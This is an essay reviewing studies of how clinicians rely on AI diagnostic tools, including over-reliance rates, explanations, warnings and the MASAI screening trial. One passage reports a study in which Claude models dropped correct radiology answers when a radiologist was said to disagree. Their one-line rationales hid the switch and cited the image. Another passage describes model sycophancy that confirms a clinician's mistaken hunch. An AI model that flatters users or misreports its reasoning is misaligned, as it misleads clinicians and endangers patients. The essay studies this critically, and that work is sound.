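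The most recent result concerns consultations, in which a doctor asks a specialist how to manage a patient. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study of internal medicine faculty. The faculty rated AI-generated advice as highly as a human specialist's, and they adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a human.

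Equal adoption doesn't show that these doctors judged the advice on its merits, though they may have. Suppose doctors receive 100 recommendations, of which 10 are bad. A careful group looks up the evidence and adopts 81 of the 90 good ones and 1 of the 10 bad ones. A careless group turns down whatever would be a nuisance to arrange, and adopts 74 good ones and 8 bad ones. If neither group cares about the label, both will adopt 82 recommendations under either name, and a researcher who counts only adoptions can't tell the groups apart.

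To tell them apart, the researcher needs a separate adoption rate for bad advice, or a record of whether the doctor opened the scan or the blood results before accepting. Gaube and colleagues did include wrong advice, and accuracy fell under both labels, which suggests that doctors did not check the advice from either source enough. Asking doctors how they feel about the software won't distinguish the two cases, yet in Strong and colleagues' review, 41 of the 57 studies that measured trust relied mainly on self-reports.

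Consultation may also be a poor standard for software to meet, because doctors often consult a specialist to avoid working out the answer themselves. *In AI we trust?*, an essay on consultation in modern medicine, points out that physicians still ask specialists for advice even though they carry guidelines and reference works in their pockets. Presumably they want the judgment of someone who knows more, not just information, and they are unlikely to check that judgment once they have it. If doctors treat AI advice as they treat a consultant's, they may scrutinize it just as little, even though no consultant would be embarrassed by a mistake.

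This equality may not last. Most of these experiments test people only when they first encounter a source. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites earlier work by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which people penalised machine experts more heavily than human ones for the same rate of error. A doctor might start by treating the two alike, then stop using the software after a week of errors.

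The label also has a small effect on people's opinions of health advice. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026) attributed advice for a character in a story to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. After allowing for the other factors the researchers varied, the source accounted for about 3% of the variation in how credible participants found the advice and about 1% of the variation in whether they thought the character should take it. These were survey answers about somebody else's health, so they are weak evidence about what a patient would do and even weaker evidence about clinicians.

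### Questioning a colleague and questioning software

Defenders of partnership can reasonably reply that the benefit-of-the-doubt argument describes bad teams. When a theatre nurse counts the swabs and tells the surgeon that one is missing, nobody thinks she is disloyal. Good colleagues expect to be questioned, and a hospital could expect the same of clinicians who work with software.

The reply works only if the ways we question colleagues also work on software, and some work better than others. Knowing a colleague's weak spots transfers very well. A radiologist may have a vague sense that the new registrar misses wrist fractures, whereas her hospital can test software for the same weakness on a thousand films and record the result.

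Asking for reasons carries over less well from colleagues to AI tools. A detector can give no reason beyond the box it draws on the image, while a language model will always supply reasons. Telling a colleague what you think and asking whether he agrees may carry over worst, although it is probably the most natural thing to type into a chat window.

Roy and colleagues tested something close to this in August 2026. They gave four of Anthropic's Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. After each model had answered from the image alone, they introduced a false finding, either through an image-analysis tool that the model could call or in a sentence in the conversation attributed to a radiologist. Claude Opus 5 abandoned a correct answer in 1 of 13 cases when the false finding came through the tool, and in 10 of 13 when it was attributed to a radiologist. The weakest model,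 Claude Haiku 4.5, abandoned its correct answers more than 80% of the time in both conditions.

This was a small pilot, and the authors acknowledge its main flaw. The model received the radiologist's sentence without asking but had to request the tool's output, so the difference may have come from how the finding arrived and not from the name attached to it. The distinction hardly matters for a physician, because when she types "I think this is emphysema, do you agree?", the model receives a doctor's opinion without asking for it.

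The models' explanations would not have alerted her. When a model abandoned a correct answer, its one-sentence rationale almost never mentioned the conflict and usually cited the image. In one case, Opus 5 first wrote that both halves of the diaphragm had their normal upward curve. After the false claim, it wrote that the curve was gone, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". Anyone who read only the second answer would have taken it for an independent reading of the film.

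Junior doctors, like AI tools, can agree with a senior clinician when they shouldn't. But consultants know this about juniors, and many have learned to ask the most junior person in the room first. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) describes how a clinician's mistaken hunch can steer the model, whose confident answer then convinces the clinician that the hunch was right. She now believes she has a second opinion, when the model has only repeated hers.

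The same paper suggests that the clinician could put the case to the model in neutral terms, record her own judgment and the model's before either is shown the other's, and ask the model to challenge the assumptions in her question. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that these safeguards work. Recording the judgments separately seems the most promising, because human readers already do this in double reading for breast screening, and it doesn't depend on the model keeping to its answer when the clinician disagrees.

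Some habits of relying on colleagues don't transfer to AI at all. A radiologist who has signed a report may later think again about a shadow behind the heart and call the physician, but software doesn't re-examine a case unless somebody runs it again. Putting the same question to a model twice mostly shows how consistent it is, so it doesn't test the first answer the way asking a second colleague would.

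### Human-like voices

Colleagues also reveal their doubts by the way they talk. When a dermatologist says "um, probably benign," the GP can tell that the diagnosis is uncertain. Designers can now give software the same mannerisms, and the worry is that people will then treat it more like a colleague.

In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) tested this with 81 laypeople, most of them under 35. Participants read short descriptions of patients, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence. A voice then recommended either the same diagnosis or a different one, and they chose again. One voice was flat and mechanical, while the other was warm and expressive, with audible breaths and the occasional "ähm". The researchers had written the advice in advance, so the hesitations were performed, and both voices gave the same reasons.

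Participants found the human-like voice more natural, warmer and more trustworthy, but no more competent. It had no measurable effect on whether they changed their diagnosis. Across both voices, they did so in 45.7% of trials when the software contradicted them, and in 1.2% when it agreed. The two voices also had very similar effects on confidence. The study doesn't rule out an effect of voice on changes of diagnosis, because that estimate is much less precise than the one for confidence, as almost nobody changed their diagnosis when the software agreed. Participants also found both voices fairly artificial, and a more convincing one might have a larger effect.

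The study didn't score diagnoses for correctness, so it can't show whether the participants who changed their minds were right to. Its more relevant finding for partnership is that confidence rose by almost a full point on a seven-point scale when the software agreed with participants, but fell by less than a tenth of a point on average when it disagreed. An AI partner that agrees with a mistaken diagnosis can therefore do harm by increasing confidence in it. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which pathologists became surer of their wrong estimates when the AI's estimates matched them.

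Clinicians might react differently to the voices, since they have more knowledge to test a recommendation against. They also have to think about how the exchange looks to the patient. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which 135 American adults had an online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex then asked an AI system for a second opinion. Participants found the doctor's assessment more credible when the AI agreed, and thought the medicine was less certain and the doctor lazier when it disagreed. MDLinx's *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* reports that disagreement made the medicine seem especially uncertain to people who already thought machines were more accurate and objective than humans.

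The study used a single conversation about everyday stress with a fictional doctor, which is too little evidence for a GP to change her practice. But it suggests that a patient would trust her less if she consulted an AI partner that openly disagreed with her in front of the patient, even though a partner is most useful when it disagrees. She could avoid this by telling the software her opinion before asking for its own, and the patient would then see two matching opinions.

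## Whether clinicians notice when the tool is wrong

When a tool's suggestion conflicts with a physician's judgment, it helps her only if she can tell which is wrong. Studies of whether clinicians can do this seem to contradict each other. In one experiment, inexperienced radiologists rated only a fifth of mammograms correctly when the tool's suggestion was wrong. In another, pathologists lost accuracy in fewer than 1% of the cases they read with a tool. Part of this difference is real, but part of it arises because the first figure is a share of the cases where the tool was wrong, while the second is a share of all cases read with a tool.

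### Measuring reliance

Suppose a radiologist reads a film alone, then looks at the tool's output and gives a final answer. If she and the tool agree from the start, the case reveals almost nothing about how she uses the tool. The informative cases are those in which only one of them is right:

- When she is right and the tool is wrong, she may give up her correct answer. Over-reliance is the share of these cases that she ends up getting wrong.
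- When she is wrong and the tool is right, she may keep her mistake. Under-reliance is the share of these cases that she still gets wrong.

A radiologist who always copied the tool would have 100% over-reliance and 0% under-reliance, and one who never looked at it would have the reverse.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both rates in 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds, and could change their own. The 736 decisions divide up like this:

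| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48, of which 17 ended wrong |
| Physician wrong at first | 171, of which 61 ended wrong | 44 |

Over-reliance was therefore 17 out of 48, or 35%, and under-reliance was 61 out of 171, or 36%. CORA still raised the physicians' average accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, because it was right far more often than it was wrong. But the average doesn't show that physicians abandoned a correct answer in about a third of the cases where CORA gave a different one. With only 48 such cases, the true over-reliance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 49%.

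Most studies that measure trust ask clinicians how far they trust the tool. This is much easier than testing whether they notice its errors, but people can doubt a recommendation and accept it anyway. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 21 short invented cases to 59 nurses and 9 physicians. Each case came with an AI recommendation, which was wrong in 11 of the 21. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, then rated their trust in it on a seven-point scale.

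On average, the clinicians trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about three quarters of a point. Yet they accepted half of them, 374 of 748. They also turned down 112 of the 680 correct ones, although that number includes 26 cases in which someone ran out of time. If a hospital surveyed these clinicians only about their trust, the lower ratings for wrong recommendations could falsely reassure it that they were catching the tool's errors.

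The gap has ordinary explanations. A nurse may accept a recommendation that looks odd to her because she has no better idea or because rejecting it would mean more work. A trust rating also describes an attitude, whereas over-reliance depends on what someone does in the few cases where the tool is wrong. Two radiologists could both rate their trust in a nodule detector at five out of seven, yet one might catch most of its misses because she always reads the film first.

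The acceptance rate of one half doesn't quite measure over-reliance either. Participants never gave their own diagnosis before they saw the recommendation, so the 374 include cases they would have got wrong without the AI.

### Experiments with deliberate errors

The most alarming figures come from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a grade for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

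| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. But the table compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with none, so the gap overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions. For example, if inexperienced radiologists would have graded 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions would have raised their score by 20 points and wrong ones would have lowered it by 40, which together make up the 60-point gap in the table.

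Jabbour and colleagues reported a smaller loss in the same year. When they gave clinicians written cases with predictions from a systematically biased model, the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that image explanations, which were meant to show the basis for the model's predictions, did not remove the effect.

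In both experiments, the clinicians could recognise wrong advice only from the case. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians better evidence and found that they still didn't use it. The physicians treated 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease. An AI system had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive". The labels were worthless, since patients in both groups recovered equally often. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

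In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of the patients who received the drug recovered, compared with 20% of those who didn't, regardless of their label. The right policy was to treat everybody. The physicians treated 89% of the patients with the favourable label but only 56% of the others, so many patients went without the drug because of their label.

In the second experiment, with 118 different physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness at 68 out of 100 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero.

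A typical physician in the second experiment gave the drug to about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 of them recover, which looks like success. To discover that the drug was useless, she had to compare them with the seven she hadn't treated, of whom about five also recovered. Because she had followed the label, she had few untreated patients whose recovery could show her it was wrong.

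Vinas and colleagues also asked the first group how reliable the AI had been and what they thought of AI in general. Neither answer predicted how much of the drug they gave, which is another reason not to substitute stated trust for observed behavior.

The physicians knew nothing about the disease except the labels, so following them was a sensible way to start. Nobody had warned them that the system might be untested. The task was also about treatment, and a radiologist who can see the film is in a better position than someone who can see only a label. The experiments are most relevant to tools whose output a clinician can't compare with anything, such as a risk score. If clinicians can miss a useless label when they learn the outcome within seconds, they are unlikely to notice one when outcomes arrive months later or go to another department.

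### Wrong advice from language models

Even physicians trained in AI can be misled by a language model's mistakes, which are written as fluently as its correct answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this effect. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, which about 70% did. One group received error-free answers. The other received answers into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes, and it scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

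GPT-4o is an old model, but its age matters less than usual here because the researchers chose the mistakes. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but there is no obvious reason why a physician would find them easier to spot. Like the mammogram experiment, the trial is limited because it compares bad advice with good advice. Some of the difference between the groups comes from good advice helping one group, rather than bad advice misleading the other.

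The study also shows that 20 hours of training were not enough to make physicians immune to bad advice. It doesn't show that the course was useless, because no untrained physicians took part. Making ChatGPT optional didn't protect the physicians either. Physicians are most likely to ask for advice when they are unsure of the answer, which is also when they are least able to recognise bad advice.

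### What the percentages are shares of

The experiments so far suggest that wrong advice does serious harm, but two recent studies of pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue, report much lower rates of harm. Both studies used working software that made its own mistakes.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. Each expert assessed 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same 20 with an AI tool. The tool was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, 25% being the minimum needed for one kind of DNA test.

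In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert who had been on the right side when working alone followed the tool to the wrong side. This is the study's automation bias rate of about 7%, but the 560 include estimates for images on which the tool was right and couldn't have misled anyone. If the tool was on the wrong side for 5 of the 20 images, for example, the experts followed it in 38 of those 140 estimates, or 27%.

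The tool led experts to move 29 estimates from the wrong side of the 25% line to the right side, and 38 from the right side to the wrong one. Yet on average their estimates got closer to the truth, which is possible because an estimate can become more accurate and still cross the line in the wrong direction. Suppose the true figure is 24%, and an expert who first estimated 15% changes her answer to 26% after seeing the tool's estimate of 30%. Her error has fallen from nine percentage points to two, but she will now send off a sample with too few tumour cells for the test, and the laboratory may miss a mutation.

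The larger study looks even more reassuring. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, tested PulmoFoundation, software that reads slides of lung tissue. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases twice, once with the software and once without, in random order and four weeks apart, which gave 5,264 pairs of diagnoses. Accuracy was 83.2% without the software and 91.7% with it. In just 32 pairs (0.6%), the pathologist was right without the software but wrong with it.

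But the software gave the wrong answer in only 120 of the 5,264, so pathologists seldom had an error to catch. When it was wrong:

- they gave the correct diagnosis in 26 cases
- they gave the same wrong diagnosis as the software in 93, of which they had got 81 wrong without it too
- they gave some other wrong diagnosis in the remaining one.

In the remaining 12 cases, a pathologist gave up a correct diagnosis and adopted the software's mistake. These cases make up 0.2% of all the assisted diagnoses and 10% of the software's errors. The 10% figure understates how readily pathologists abandoned correct diagnoses, because they had been right alone in at most 39 of the 120 cases where the software was wrong. The rate of over-reliance was therefore at least 12 out of 39, or 31%.

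The same calculation for CORA gives a surprisingly similar result:

| | Chanda and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made with the tool | 736 | 5,264 |
| Tool wrong | 92 (12.5%) | 120 (2.3%) |
| Correct answers given up after wrong advice | 17 | 12 |
| As a share of all decisions | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| As a share of the tool's errors | 18% | 10% |
| As a share of the errors where the clinician had been right alone | 35% | at least 31% |

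The dermatologists did ten times worse than the pathologists across all decisions, but the two groups may have behaved much alike in the cases where they could have been led away from a correct answer. The pathologists did so well overall mainly because their software was rarely wrong. The numbers at the bottom of the table are based on 17 and 12 events, too few to conclude that a third is typical of clinicians in general.

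For a hospital that wants to know how much new harm the software does, the relevant figure is the 0.2%, and the hospital has good reason to be pleased with it. For a patient whose slide the software has misread, the relevant figure is the 78% of cases (93 of 120) in which pathologists repeated the software's mistake. Most of them would have made the same mistake without the software, but that makes no difference to the patient. The 78% also matters to anyone relying on a pathologist to catch the software's errors, because it shows that she usually won't.

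Some of the changes in both pathology studies are also noise, because people sometimes change their minds when they reread a slide a month later. In at least 19 of the 32 pairs in which accuracy fell, the software was correct, so the pathologist can't have been copying its mistake. A few of the 12 harmful changes, and rather more of the 38 in the tumour-cell study, might have happened without AI. To find out how many, researchers would need a group that reads every slide twice without the software.

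Under-reliance was a bigger problem than over-reliance in the PulmoFoundation trial. Pathologists using the software still got about 8.3% of diagnoses wrong, or roughly 437. The software had also been wrong in 94 of these, but in the other 340 or so it had shown the pathologist the correct diagnosis. Warning pathologists to be more sceptical in response to this trial could easily do more harm than good.

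### Why some clinicians catch more errors

Researchers need enough errors to count, so they usually plant far more than a clinician would see at work. The advice was wrong in 30% of the later mammograms and in just over half of the nurses' cases, while the lung software had an error rate of 2.3%. This difference could distort the results in either direction. Someone who keeps finding mistakes ought to become suspicious and catch more of them. At a 2.3% error rate, a radiologist reading forty films in an evening would see about one error, after a long run of correct outputs had given her reason to expect another correct one.

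Frequent errors don't seem to make people as suspicious as one might expect. The participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study learned after every case whether the recommendation had been right, and lost points if they had accepted a wrong one. The first four recommendations were correct. The fifth was wrong, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it. Participants accepted 51% of the later wrong recommendations. The later cases may have been harder, so this doesn't prove that participants got worse, but there is no sign that they learned to catch errors.

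Expertise usually helps clinicians resist a tool's mistakes. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far each expert moved from her own estimate towards the tool's, on a scale from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it. The average was 0.51, so a typical expert who had estimated 20% and then saw the tool's estimate of 40% would settle on about 30%. Experts with more years of experience moved less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates, though the effect of confidence was small.

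Roy and colleagues cite an older analysis of computer-aided detection by Povyakalo and colleagues, in which the software slightly raised the sensitivity of the weakest readers but lowered that of the six best by 14.5 percentage points. Good readers have more correct answers to lose, because when a tool misses a cancer that only an expert would have seen, only an expert can be misled. A hospital therefore can't assume that its best radiologists are safe from the tool's errors because they are the least inclined to follow it.

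The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues had their experts estimate half of the images against a ten-second countdown. The experts followed the tool to the wrong side of 25% in 19 of 280 cases, both with and without the countdown. But in those cases their average error was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. They also gave the tool's estimate slightly more weight under the countdown. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite a study outside medicine in which people who had 25 seconds disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often than people who had 10. A countdown doesn't reproduce the pressure of a backlog well, because a pathologist with a backlog can choose which slides to hurry over.

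Whether clinicians catch an error probably depends most on whether they have something to check the output against. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to a tool when its output is harder to verify, and that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often. This fits the hospital study in which radiologists disputed the AI's output on chest CTs but not on hand X-rays. It also fits a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, which Choudhury and colleagues contrast with their own. In the 2025 experiment, 223 dermatologists judging images in their own specialty relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, and mostly kept their own opinions.

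Having the image doesn't always protect clinicians from the tool's errors, though. The radiologists who followed wrong BI-RADS suggestions had the mammogram in front of them. A BI-RADS grade is partly a matter of judgement, and when a radiologist hesitates between two neighbouring grades, nothing on the film will settle it. A suggestion can easily sway her, and she may not feel that she has given up her own judgement. She should be harder to sway about a fracture she can see on the image.

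### Explanations, citations and warnings

One remedy is to have the tool show its reasons, so that clinicians can see when they are bad. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies on explanations or ways of communicating uncertainty. In 38 of them, explanations such as heat maps and similar past cases made the output easier to interpret or improved accuracy. In 22, some kinds of explanation made the task more tiring or led people to over-rely on the tool. Some studies found both.

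The studies that included wrong advice are less encouraging. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, image explanations did not remove the effect of the biased model. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that physicians often did no better, and sometimes did worse, after a biased answer from a language model, and that reading the model's reasoning didn't help. *AI Consilium* mentions work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

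An explanation can expose a mistake only if it looks different when the tool is wrong. If a tool diagnoses pneumonia and its heat map highlights a shadow in the lower left lung, the map will reassure a radiologist whether the shadow is pneumonia or fluid from heart failure. The map shows her where to look, but the hard part is deciding what the shadow is.

Citations seem more promising, because a physician can read the source and judge whether it supports the answer. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians to do that before they decided whether to change their own answers. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, she switched in 77% of cases if she thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, and in 34% if she thought none did. Citations therefore helped physicians accept good advice, but they also made bad advice more persuasive. When the physician was right and CORA was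 wrong, she gave up her answer in 15 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support CORA, and in 2 of 25 if none did.

The physicians had good reason to treat a supporting source as evidence that CORA's answer was correct. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians who rated it found a supporting source, and on 66% of the others. But a source can be genuine and relevant and still not apply to the patient in question. The study also can't show that the citations caused the physicians to switch answers, because support wasn't assigned at random. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have read CORA's sources more generously.

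*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a warning in a randomised trial. 72 physicians with training in AI judged six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of them. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a percentage and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The light was based on ratings from three language models from different families. The group that saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

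This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can work, although the true gain could be as small as 1.4 points. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the light. The light was probably more useful, since a physician can't tell from an overall accuracy figure which of the six recommendations to doubt. Unlike an explanation, the light comes from models other than the one that made the mistake. It will fail when all the models make the same mistake, and a green light on a wrong answer could then make a physician surer of it than she would have been with no light.

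The remaining proposal is sequential reading, which makes clinicians commit to an answer before they see the tool's output. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* supports this, reporting that physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first, particularly if a language model's explanation came with it. But in Chanda and colleagues' study, all the physicians recorded an answer before they saw CORA's, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted.

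### From the laboratory to the clinic

None of these experiments shows how often clinicians catch a tool's errors in practice. The participants knew they were in a study and that no patient would suffer if they were wrong. They couldn't order another scan, look up earlier images or ask a colleague. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies of language models have used fixed written cases, whereas a physician in a consultation is still asking questions and forming ideas when the advice arrives. Something the patient says next may help her notice that a suggestion is wrong.

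Those differences suggest that clinicians would catch more errors in practice, but others suggest they would catch fewer. A radiologist at work may have used the same tool for a year and found it right nearly every time, and she has a queue to clear. An hour-long experiment can't reproduce those conditions, or the loss of skill that might follow years of relying on a tool. "Augmentation or erosion?" warns against applying the mammogram figures to practice because the radiologists were reacting to an imaginary product.

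A hospital could measure its clinicians' over-reliance on the tool by recording each radiologist's first reading before showing her the tool's output. It would then need to establish the correct reading only for the films on which she and the tool disagreed. The main obstacle is the number of films required. If a tool is wrong on 2.3% of films, and the radiologist alone would be right on a third of those, then she could abandon a correct reading for the tool's wrong one on only seven or eight films in every 1,000. Collecting 80 such cases would take more than 10,000 films, and even then the hospital could only estimate its rate of over-reliance as, for example, between 20% and 40%.

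## Whether human checking still improves the diagnosis

A radiologist who catches half of her nodule detector's mistakes can still make its results worse, because she will also overrule it on some films where it was right. Experiments on over-reliance count the mistakes that clinicians miss, but a hospital also has to count the ones they introduce to know whether checking helps its patients.

### When checking pays

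Suppose a tool is wrong for a share *e* of patients. A clinician checks every output, corrects a share *c* of the errors and wrongly overrides a share *o* of the correct outputs. The errors that remain are those she leaves alone plus those she introduces:

error after checking = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × o

Without her the error rate would be e, so checking lowers it only if:

e × c > (1 − e) × o

The left side is the share of patients whose wrong result she corrects, and the right side is the share whose correct result she changes to a wrong one. The table applies this to two imaginary radiologists who check a tool with a 5% error rate. All figures in the table are illustrative.

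| Per 1,000 films | Corrects 40%, overrides 3% | Corrects 60%, overrides 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the tool makes | 50 | 50 |
| Errors the radiologist corrects | 20 | 30 |
| Correct outputs she overrides | 28.5 | 9.5 |
| Errors that remain | 58.5 | 29.5 |
| Error rate after checking | 5.85% | 2.95% |

The radiologist in the first column rarely overrules the tool wrongly, but her patients would get more accurate results if she accepted every output. The tool gives 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so she has 19 times as many chances to introduce an error as to correct one. To avoid lowering overall accuracy, she could override no more than about 2.1% of the correct outputs.

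The condition gets harder to meet as tools improve. If the tool's error rate fell to 1%, a radiologist who corrected 60% of its errors would have to override fewer than one in 165 of its correct outputs to improve on the tool's accuracy.

Real clinicians can fail this test by a wide margin. In the trial of PulmoFoundation, software that reads slides of lung tissue, pathologists corrected 26 of the software's 120 wrong outputs, or 22%. But they also gave a wrong diagnosis in about 340 of the 5,144 cases where the software was right, or nearly 7%. The software alone would have been wrong in 2.3% of cases, while the pathologists who used it were wrong in 8.3%. The trial still looks like a success when the pathologists' results with the software are compared with their results without it, because their accuracy rose by more than eight points.

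Removing the pathologists on this evidence would be rash. All eight read the same 658 cases, so the 120 wrong outputs presumably come from only 15 cases. The software may also do much worse on another hospital's slides.

The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. If the first radiologist's 20 corrections catch cancers the AI missed, and her 28 or 29 mistaken overrides lead only to unnecessary CT scans, most patients would want her to keep checking.

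She could also check fewer films. Suppose the tool is wrong on 2% of the easiest 900 films and 32% of the hardest 100, for 50 errors in all. If she checks only the hard films, and corrects and overrides the tool at the same rates as before, about 39 errors remain, compared with 50 if she checks none and 58.5 if she checks them all. In practice she would probably do worse on hard films than on easy ones, and the hospital would need a way to identify the hard films in advance.

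### Breast screening in Sweden

The large Swedish screening trial MASAI divided the work in a similar way. According to Lund University, the software marked suspicious findings for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them would read it, so a radiologist still read every mammogram. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is standard.

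*Augmentation or erosion?* reports the results for 105,934 women. With the software, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. The final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), added interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

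The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because any extra cancer found at screening raises the figure, even one that would never have harmed the woman. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 6.4 out of 7.95 with the software. The software group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 found at screening but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not otherwise have been detected before the next round.

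Finding the additional cancers early may still save lives. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, considers this a real benefit because most of them were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women had unnecessary treatment.

This trial is the best evidence there is on combining radiologists with software. Radiologists with the software did at least as well as two radiologists without it, with a little over half as much reading. But the trial provides little evidence about the software alone, because no group of women had their mammograms read only by software. It therefore can't show whether the radiologists corrected more errors by the software than they added themselves. It also can't separate the effect of the software's marks from the effect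 of having a second radiologist read the riskiest films.

### Physicians and language models

Trials of language models more often include a test of the model working alone. In the best known, a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Access to GPT-4 hardly helped them. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a median score of 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

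Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians had written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but they didn't test these explanations. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later trials have had more encouraging results.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 physicians the same cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The physician and the model each assessed the case, and the model then described where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Physicians scored 82% or 85% with the model, depending on whether the physician or the model went first, and 75% without it. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of physicians who used it.

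Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement since the first trial to how they tailored the model, because the model's score when working alone had hardly changed. They may be right, but their physicians were also more used to AI. Only 8% had never used a generative model, compared with 32% in the first trial.

The ALLIANCE trial, reported in September 2026, tested Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have certified for medical use. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes how 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, diagnosed three rare conditions using either the tool or their usual resources. Physicians with the tool gave the right disease as their top diagnosis in 33.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% for the others. They spent 94 seconds per case, while the others spent 206.

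Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) adds that both groups had started at about 23%, so the tool helped, but no more than ordinary searching did. Prof. Valmed also scored 33.3% on its own. With only three cases, a tool that always solved one and never solved the other two would get that score, so the figure is weak evidence of how it would do on other diseases. The physicians also became overconfident. Those with the tool were on average 57% confident in diagnoses that were right a third of the time.

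If the time saving holds up in practice, it is useful because a physician who reaches the same answer two minutes sooner can spend that time with the patient. The risk is that she will instead move on to the next case, overconfident in the diagnosis she has just made.

In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied treatment plans instead of diagnoses, but on a much larger scale. They asked 250 Chinese physicians to write plans for difficult cases, and scored each plan out of 100 for how fully it met requirements set by a panel of senior specialists. Physicians averaged 53 unaided, 61 with a searchable version of the AI system's reference material, and 66 with the system itself. More than half of the gain came from access to the reference material. Working alone, the system wrote shorter plans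 that scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians who used it.

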